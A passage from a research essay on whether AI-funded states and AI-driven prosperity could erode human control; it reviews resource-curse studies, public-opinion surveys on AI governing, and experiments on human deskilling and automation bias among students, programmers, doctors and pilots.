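Their second criticism was that most of the two centuries could show little about oil, because no country produced even $100 of it per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often as those with it.

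This result holds with fixed effects, but its size is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, and acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, consider whether the curse exists only in certain times and places, since the United States and Canada stayed democratic through large resource booms.

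The evidence gives modest support to the claim that people find it harder to win control from a government that doesn't need their money. It is much less informative about whether prosperity can hide a loss of control, because most people in these states never had much control to lose. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on existing democracies.

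### Which revenue counts as tax

The theory is about where a government's money comes from, but most studies measured how much oil a country produced. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from other revenue. They report the strongest evidence so far of a political resource curse, which they find is a long-term effect driven by the make-up of government revenue, mostly through oil. They also conclude that resource wealth harms democracy and doesn't merely help whatever government is already in power, which conflicts with the studies that found no effect on democracies.

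An earlier version of *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) covers 159 countries from 1990 to 2010. In 29 of them, less than 60% of government revenue came from taxes unrelated to natural resources. Only three of these (Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela) averaged at least 50 out of 100 for democracy, a lenient standard. But the evidence that collecting more tax makes a country more democratic was mixed. A government's other income seems to matter more than the amount it taxes.

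Their dataset also corrects an error that could recur with AI. International databases often count oil companies' corporate tax as ordinary tax revenue, although it frees the government from relying on its citizens' taxes just as royalties do. A state that lived on corporate tax from a few AI companies would appear in those databases to depend on them. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in OECD countries in 2022. For comparison, they put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

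### Does paying tax make people watch the government?

The usual explanation for the resource curse comes from European history. Kings who needed taxes had to bargain with the people who paid them, and parliaments gained power in the process. But Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money.

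Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested the explanation with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends on transfers from the central government. Some paid a simulated district tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Using a survey and a postcard campaign, Paler found that the tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against the politician in office. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's replication database, other researchers reran her data and code in 2022 and reproduced seven of eight claims, though the entry records the outcome as "failed".

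Paler also told some participants how the district spent its money. With that information, people in the windfall group cared as much about misuse as people in the tax group. Taxes may therefore increase scrutiny partly by prompting people to find out how money is spent, and a government that published clear accounts of its AI revenue might get some of the same scrutiny. But people who care about misuse may still be unable to stop it, and those living on an AI-funded allowance would have no taxes to withhold.

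The kind of tax may matter too. *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2018) found that tax revenue is still associated with greater accountability in developing countries, mainly because of direct taxes such as income tax. These are also the taxes most at risk if AI replaces workers.

### Norway and the order of events

In 1995, fuel exports were worth 13.5% of Norway's economy, close to Syria's 15% and slightly above the 12% that Ross lists for Iran in 1983. Yet Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries, and its state has saved more than $1.7 trillion of oil wealth in a fund, or over $300,000 per person.

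When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a press that kept watch on both. Voters could already remove the government that received the oil money, whereas nobody could vote out the Gulf's ruling families, who could use their oil money to stay in power. Ross likewise saw no visible harm to democracy from large discoveries in Britain or the United States.

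If the order of events explains the difference, that is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI now, because their institutions also came first. It also suggests that they should decide who owns and spends AI revenue before it becomes large, because a government that can fund itself without taxing voters has less reason to accept new limits on how it uses the money.

But Norway tests only the effect of a large windfall, because its government still depends on its people. It gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, drill and serve in the army. An early democratic start does not guarantee safety either. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while it lived largely on oil, then lost its democracy under presidents who controlled the oil money. Historians disagree about how much the oil was to blame.

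### Europe's tax base

European governments are far from being funded by AI, and in the near term automation may leave them short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models countries that, like most of the EU, tax work more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education from taxes.

If a government taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, and automation moves €5 of every €100 of income from wages to profits, the government collects €1 less on that €100. Its total revenue can still rise as the economy grows, but more slowly than the economy does.

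In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If people want more public services as they get richer and the state provides them, the EU's deficit as a share of value added (roughly the economy's total income) rises by nearly one percentage point. Almost all of this increase comes from the shift away from wages. If the state instead keeps services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Public services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, compared with the 11.3% people would want.

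If foreigners own the new machines, much of the income leaves the country, and the deficit rises even if the state doesn't expand services. Governments could offset this by tying benefits to prices or wages, so that benefits grow more slowly than the economy. People on benefits would then be no poorer, but their share of national income would shrink.

This result comes from a model, which leaves out any rise in unemployment. It still counts against the idea that AI will quickly make governments independent of taxpayers. A government with a growing deficit needs its taxpayers more, and they can bargain over what they get in return. The danger Drago and Laine describe would come later, if governments closed the gap by taxing AI profits and those taxes became their main source of income. A tax on spending wouldn't necessarily avoid this danger, because if the state pays people an allowance and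 takes back a fifth of it when they shop, it is collecting its own money.

### How AI income differs from oil income

Ross quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help to generate it. AI could fit the condition about few people well, but it fits the one about direct payment badly, because the money goes first to companies, which states have to tax.

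Taxing AI companies is harder than taxing an oil field, which can't move, because they can transfer their software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*). Many governments could therefore end up like oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit and Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of an oil curse. This would do little for human control, since neither the government nor its citizens would have much power over the companies. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, collected by the country where the customer is. It could bring in the missing revenue, but if it replaced taxes on work, it would also bring the country closer to a rentier state.

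Income from AI also takes more investment to maintain than income from oil. A good oil field can produce for decades, whereas an AI model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. A ruler who seized an AI company and stopped investing might have little left after a few years. The state would have to keep investors and engineers happy, which limits what it can do, but it could still ignore the wishes of other workers, such as nurses and bus drivers.

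Competition could remove the windfall. If many companies sell equally good AI, they have to cut their prices until they earn little more than their costs, and most of the gains go to customers. Drago and Laine assume instead that a few AI companies will be able to take a share of all economic activity. If they are wrong, AI profits may be too small to fund a state, although workers could still lose their bargaining power.

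The oil record may be too reassuring in one respect. Oil replaces taxes but not soldiers, clerks or teachers, whom AI might replace. Qatar is perhaps the closest existing example of a state that hardly needs its own citizens' work, since foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of its population. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world, though they can't vote out their emir. But they are few enough for the state to treat generously, and the foreigners who do most of the work don't share this wealth and can't vote.

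## Surveys on letting AI make public decisions

Citizens of democracies, unlike most people in the Gulf's oil states, can vote out their rulers, so an elected government that ceded decisions to AI would normally need voters to agree, or at least not to object. If gains from AI build support for ceding decisions, people who benefit from AI should be more willing than others to let it govern. Surveys can measure how many people say they would accept this, but it is much harder to find out whether they would accept it because they have gained from AI.

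### Trust in chatbots and trust in politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that collects public views on AI, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues with about 1,000 people at a time. Its index report for 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*, says that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, a widely repeated figure.

The participants don't seem to have compared their chatbots with elected officials directly. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) reports that in the fourth round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Some people presumably trusted both, so the share who trusted their chatbot but not their officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. The organisation has also reported the share who trusted their chatbot as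 50%. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), gives the 58% as the result for a different question, whether AI could make better decisions than local representatives.

The index report puts agreement with that second idea at only 37%. It was 38% in the fourth round (May 2025, 1,058 people) and the sixth (August 2025, 1,032 people), and 36.6% in the ninth (1,103 people in 69 countries). *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, another of the organisation's posts, reports that agreement rose slightly each round between March and August 2025. But even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these figures are consistent with no change. If AI's benefits were quickly winning people over, one would expect a visible rise.

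The samples weren't random either. Participants in the ninth round came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to digital tools than the world's population.

People can also believe that AI could decide better without wanting it to decide. Asked in the ninth round how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% of participants chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Participants also said there are decisions AI should never make, even if it decided more accurately than humans: 70.6% said this about setting a criminal sentence and 65.8% about deciding the rules everyone lives under.

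Only 3.7% of participants wanted AI to decide for them, but this probably makes people look more hostile to AI than they are, because only 8.4% wanted another human to decide. Most wanted to decide for themselves, which no large country allows for most decisions. Of the few willing to hand decisions over, almost a third preferred AI. The answers also depend on how the question describes the AI's role. A third of participants chose an AI that quickly applies existing rules over a longer meeting in person. The imaginary tax office handed over its rulings to a similar system, which only applied the tax code, but did so faster.

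### A poll of American voters under 40

In November 2025, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, published a poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, which it had commissioned from the polling company Rasmussen Reports. Of these voters, 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy. Rasmussen Reports put opposition at 49%, with 10% unsure. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that 36% would let AI determine people's rights, and 35% would let it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

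In the full question, which Rasmussen Reports published with the results, the pollster first told people that many Americans are unhappy with how effective government officials, agencies and politicians are. It also asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. Both make a yes more likely. The Washington Times quoted the question without the part about unhappiness, so its readers couldn't tell that the pollster had raised the subject. To measure the effect of that part, Rasmussen would have had to ask half the sample a version without it.

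Heartland's own explanation doesn't fit the claim that gains build support. Donald Kendal, who directs its Socialism Research Center, said that young voters feel the current system is failing them economically and politically, and are turning to anything that promises a solution. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist quoted by The Washington Times, also thought the answers reflected dissatisfaction with human government more than optimism about technology. If they are right, hardship as well as prosperity could lead people to hand decisions to AI, as a food shortage led a Roman crowd to demand that Augustus become dictator.

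### Attitudes in Britain and Japan

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, found much more resistance. In November 2024, they surveyed samples designed to represent adults in Britain and Japan. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). One was AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and the other was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second use a 1.

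Age doesn't seem to explain the gap between the British and American results. Younger Britons were more favourable, but someone 30 years younger scored only about 0.3 points higher on average, which would leave a typical 25-year-old well below 2. The wording probably matters more, since the word "robots" may put people off as much as a reminder of bad government encourages them. The countries also differ, and the American poll took place a year later.

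*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analyses questions from the same surveys about AI in the civil service. Together, the two papers show how belief in the benefits of AI relates to support for giving it different amounts of power. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. The last two columns of the table show how much support rises with each extra point of agreement, after allowing for age, education, political views, trust, fear of AI and several other characteristics.

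| Use of AI | Average support, UK | Average support, Japan | Rise per step, UK | Rise per step, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in administration | 2.72 | 3.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Complex tasks in administration | 2.23 | 2.75 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

People who see benefits in AI are much more willing than others to let it do administrative work, but only slightly more willing to let it replace politicians. In Britain, people who fully agree that AI is beneficial score about two points higher than those who fully disagree on support for AI doing routine tasks, but only about half a point higher on support for letting it decide for politicians. This gap is partly because so few Britons chose anything above 1 on the question about politicians, but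 the pattern is similar in Japan, where answers were more spread out.

These are correlations, so they don't establish that seeing benefits makes people more supportive. People who already like AI may be quicker to notice its benefits. Agreeing that AI has beneficial applications is also different from having benefited from it.

Support for AI in administration matters for human control, even among people who would never let it replace politicians. Each ruling AI makes in the tax office is a single task, but thousands of them together determine how the state treats people who care for a sick relative. If nobody can explain or change the pattern in these rulings, AI is governing part of society even though it has only completed individual tasks.

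The findings on trust in government don't fit Heartland's explanation well. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI decide for politicians, and in Britain there was no clear relationship. But right-leaning Britons were more supportive than left-leaning ones, which matches the American poll, where 55% of conservatives and 28% of liberals were in favour.

The OECD's 2025 survey of trust in public institutions asked people about six things governments might achieve by using AI. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to their needs, and 42% that it would lower costs. Only 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, and 35% weren't confident of any of the six. Many people therefore already expect both better services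 and weaker human control.

The OECD suggests that governments can start with AI uses the public already supports, show clear benefits, build trust and then expand AI into more sensitive areas. The second link describes almost the same process, but the OECD recommends it, together with safeguards. Whether it would reduce human control depends on whether the safeguards still work once AI is used in the sensitive areas.

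### An experiment on tax, welfare and bail

Most of this research can't separate causes from correlations. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 12.4% used experiments within surveys. One experiment of this kind bears directly on the idea that early success could hide a loss of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read about three public services in random order: tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessments for bail. For each service, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. The tax versions were as follows:

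- **Human:** Officials check returns by hand, which is slow and sometimes leads to mistakes.
- **Benefits only:** An AI system checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive much sooner and the office costs less to run.
- **Dependency:** The benefits are the same, but the office has laid off many auditors. When the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody has the expertise to find the cause, and going back to human checks is hardly possible.
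- **Contestability:** The benefits are the same, and officials still have to sign every assessment, but they have time to review very few. AI also handles the first review of any objection, so a taxpayer must go to court to get a human one.
- **Assessability:** The benefits are the same, but nobody knows what criteria the AI uses. The manufacturer keeps them secret, and critics suspect that the system favours the wealthy.

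The welfare versions followed the same plan. In the human version, an application usually took four to six weeks, while in the benefits version, the system often approved simple cases within 24 hours. Participants had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. They then rated their trust in the government and their sense of losing control over important decisions, each from 1 to 7. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same.

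Average trust was 3.21 among people who read the human version and 3.71 among those who read only about benefits. But those who read only about benefits also had a stronger sense of losing control, at about 4.5 compared with 4.14. Among people who read about one of the three problems, trust was lower than for the human version, and the sense of losing control was about 5.4. On that scale, 45% of people who read the human version scored above the midpoint, compared with 82% of those who read the dependency version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

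The increase in trust offers some support for the second link, because people thought better of a government after reading that its AI worked well. But it doesn't show that they were more willing to cede decisions, and the share who wanted more AI fell from 45% to 23%. Wuttke and colleagues think the share fell because the benefits version had already given people most of what they wanted. That is plausible, since someone happy with an AI that checks every return has no reason to ask for more. The answers therefore can't show whether the benefits made anyone more willing to hand over power.

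The results count somewhat against masking. People who read only good news still felt that control was slipping away, so better services didn't completely distract them. But the text told them that an AI system was processing every return, while a real taxpayer might notice only that the refund came early.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the dependency version. It resembles the imaginary tax office in its tenth year, except that the system in the experiment has already made errors that nobody can explain. People may have objected to those errors more than to the lost expertise. The contestability version also calls the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which encourages a negative answer. A version in which the office lost its expertise while its rulings stayed excellent would better test whether people object to losing control when nothing has gone wrong.

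Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which the public at first trusts AI because it is efficient, governments use more of it, and people later turn against it as they become aware of the problems. They predict a backlash, unlike the claim that good times hide the loss of control until it is too late. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because different people read the different versions on the same day and nobody lived through the change.

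### Principles that voters trade away

People who tell a pollster that humans should stay in charge may still vote for a politician who would hand decisions to AI, if they like the politician's other policies. Graham and Svolik (2020) studied a similar trade-off among American voters in *Democracy in America*. In their main experiment, a nationally representative sample chose between pairs of invented candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also held undemocratic positions, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party.

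Almost all Americans say they support democracy, but Graham and Svolik found in *Democracy in America* that only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for taking an undemocratic position. Voters with stronger party loyalty or more extreme policy views were less willing to do so. The paper also examines the 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, in which the Republican candidate assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before and after the assault.

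In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale press release, Svolik said that the usual survey questions don't measure whether people will act on their democratic values when it means giving up something politically. The same is probably true of surveys about AI, since the 65.8% of people who say AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under give up nothing by saying so.

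But the comparison with AI is loose. An undemocratic candidate usually takes power away from the other party's voters, which a loyal supporter may not mind. A government that hands decisions to AI could weaken everyone's influence, including that of its own supporters. The voters in the study also gave up democratic principles for a party or policies they liked, not for higher incomes. The study therefore shows that people may not defend a principle when they vote, but it doesn't show that prosperity would make them less willing to defend it.

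### Opposition to AI

More Americans are worried about AI than excited about it, and residents of many towns have opposed new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Jedlička expects this sort of countermovement, but it is weak evidence about whether the gains from AI make people more willing to cede decisions to it. People who live near a data centre face drawbacks that users elsewhere don't, so their opposition doesn't show how people behave when they mostly benefit. They can also block a data centre without changing who makes decisions in their tax office. Even people who worry that AI will kill everyone may still let it do routine tasks, such as filling in their tax returns.

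According to *How the World Lives with AI*, people who use AI more are also more afraid of its effect on the economy. Although 53% of participants expected AI to improve their community's well-being, 55% expected it to make good jobs harder to find. This suggests that gains from using AI don't automatically lead people to support giving it power. Chatbot users' ratings of their own conversations, covered in a later section, show more directly how people feel when they defer to AI.

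### Testing whether gains raise support

None of these studies has shown that economic gains themselves make people more willing to hand decisions to AI. Wuttke and colleagues came closest, but they described faster services and lower administrative costs to people who received neither, and the clearest favourable effect was on trust in government. The surveys by Pickering and colleagues link support to a belief in benefits, while the explanation for the American poll's results is dissatisfaction. Paler's experiment in Indonesia, covered in the previous section, is closer in one way because it tested whether the source of public money affects how closely people watch the government, but that money had nothing to do with AI.

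A better study would give people real gains and then ask them to make a choice with consequences. For example, a city introducing AI in its tax office could randomly divide volunteers into three groups. The first would receive nothing, the second £300 described as a saving in the city's budget, and the third £300 described as a saving from AI. A year later, everyone would vote on whether to keep enough trained officials to explain and overrule the system's decisions, at a cost of £20 a year per household. The city would have to act on the result. Each person would also choose whether AI or an official should settle their own next tax dispute, knowing the official would take three months longer.

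If the third group were less willing than the second to pay for officials, that would be good evidence that gains credited to AI build support for handing decisions to it. If both paid groups were less willing than the first by the same amount, extra money would be making people less watchful, whatever its source. The second link would be in doubt if the third group were as protective of human control as the others, or more so. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share voting against the officials would take about 1,400 people per group.

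A single payment of £300 is very different from ten years of rising incomes. The city could repeat the payments and the vote every year to see whether people become more willing to give up the officials as they get used to the money.

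## Studies of human skill after AI assistance

If voters paid to keep officials who could overrule an AI system, the money would be wasted unless those officials stayed good at the work. In the models described earlier, people are assumed to lose skills they hand over to AI. Researchers have tested this on students, programmers, doctors and pilots, mostly over minutes or months. Their results bear on the third link, that handing over decisions weakens the ability to take them back. So far, there is better evidence that AI keeps people from learning a skill than that it makes them lose one they already have.

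### Learning less while doing better

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher first went over a topic, then the students practised, and finally they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, while others had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third set had a tutor version of GPT-4, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the scores, which work out as follows on a scale of 0 to 100:

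| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4 chat | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4 tutor giving hints | 65 | 32 |

Students who had practised with the ordinary chat did 17% worse on the exam than those who had used only books, a difference of about five points out of 100. The tutor version had no measurable effect on exam scores, although it more than doubled practice scores.

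The students' most common message to the ordinary chat was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think students probably learned less mainly because they asked for solutions instead of working them out, rather than because of GPT-4's mistakes. Students who used the chat did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Higher practice scores masked a decline in the learning they were supposed to reflect, on the scale of a single lesson.

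These students got less out of their practice, but none of them had lost a skill. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show how long the gap lasted. The 17% is therefore a poor basis for the forgetting rate in Park and colleagues' model.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in American adults after 10–15 minutes. In the first experiment, people did 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before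 the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller, at 71% compared with 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well at the start.

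*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to office work, run as part of a research programme at Anthropic. The trial gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The average score was 50% in the AI group and 67% in the other, according to InfoQ (2026). This 17-point gap is about a quarter of the higher score, which makes it larger than the 17% difference in the Turkish trial. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

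The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work, which is one of the skills people most need to supervise code written by AI. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Four people who let the AI write everything finished fastest and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also let it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are too small to prove much by themselves, but all three trials suggest that most of the harm comes from asking AI for answers.

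In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. An employer who wants staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

Some studies found no harm. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor* (2024), Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes, and those students improved more in grammar. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026), medical students prepared cases with and without a chatbot built around their course. They later remembered at least as much when they had used the chatbot, though the memory test was worth only two points. Both tools were designed for teaching, like the version of GPT-4 that gave hints.

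*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that how often people asked AI for help did not predict how much they improved, after adjusting for their initial ability and their own effort. But if AI does harm by replacing people's own effort, adjusting for effort will hide much of that harm.

The longest of these studies, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), used records of 10,419 people who practised competitive programming online between 2018 and 2025. A pattern of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The paper's explanation is that contests which ban AI admit people who use it to help them practise and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. If so, the imaginary tax office could test recruits without AI to identify those who can work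 without it, but it would still need enough of them to pass.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, the doctors missed them in about six more patients out of every 100 after the AI was introduced.

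Nobody assigned patients at random, so the growths may not have been equally common in the two groups, and the season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. However, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026), another review, notes that detection fell even though the known differences between patients and procedures should have raised it. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled doctors.

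A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Across the three phases, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

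The two studies conflict less than they seem. The statistical range for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so they could have lost almost as much as the Polish doctors. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had about 17 months more practice than in the first, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

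Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once people stop using AI. If it does, the third link would be weaker, because doctors who can recover just by working without AI have lost a habit of attention more than a skill. The Norwegian trial comes closest of these studies to measuring recovery, but it doesn't track how quickly doctors relearned, and much in Lambiotte's model depends on that speed.

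Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. Most could still control the aircraft by hand and read the basic instruments, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 made no significant error. Seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing.

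The researchers also secretly turned off the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it properly. When the altimeter failed, 12 of the 16 followed it to the wrong altitude, and five never checked the other altimeters, which still worked. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

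Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) had earlier found the same division when they trained pilots, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Most office work is of this second kind.

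Park and colleagues treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of ability, which assumes that almost all of them could once do the task. Their figure for drivers, a 30% decline, comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who retested 13 people after three years and found that spatial memory had declined more in those who relied more on satellite navigation. The correlation was strong, but it doesn't show how large the decline was.

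### Checking after a run of correct answers

A skilled official may also miss errors because she has stopped looking for them. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with only the basic instruments. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors. Casner and Schooler found that people struggle to concentrate on an automated system that rarely fails.

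*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read ten breast scans with correct suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They then read 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing them from a general tendency to defer to AI.

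*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined more directly how the order of events affects people supervising AI agents that write code. Some of the agents' errors were obvious, and others had no visible signs. People were more likely to catch a hidden error right after an obvious one, but this advantage shrank if the agent did even one task correctly in between. An official in the tax office might see hundreds of good drafts between two bad ones.

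Experience with software doesn't necessarily prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which gathers evidence on how people supervise agents, describes experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code which passes its tests is correct. People keep making these assumptions because they save a lot of time and are usually right.

Even attentive people may add little when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers improved people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the improvement was only 5 points, which could easily be chance. So the AI didn't make people less accurate on these questions, but people were of little use as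 a check on it.

Some people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples with an AI that consistently misclassified one type, then classified more samples by themselves. Those warned that the AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias.

Lapses of attention should be easier to reverse than lost skills, because one obvious failure can make people careful again, at least briefly. But a slow loss of control may never produce an obvious failure.

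### Long division and other skills nobody misses

Most adults have forgotten how to do long division, but it is hard to argue that they have lost control of anything. Many of the skills AI replaces may be like this. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accountants, who let software do the calculations and spend their time on better tax strategies. If AI only takes over work like this, the time saved is worth the lost skill.

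Someone who uses a calculator still needs a rough sense of numbers. If she divides 8,463 by 31 and the screen shows 2,730, she can tell that she has mistyped something, because 30 times 2,730 is far more than 8,463. She doesn't need long division to notice the error or to decide what to calculate. A skill matters for human control if people need it to set aims, recognise a wrong result or change course.

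Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They left out questions about writing code, since anyone can look up the correct syntax, and tested whether people could understand code and find its faults. For pilots, tuning an old radio beacon may be as dispensable as long division, and all but one of the 16 could still tune one. But many of them struggled to work out where they were and what to do next.

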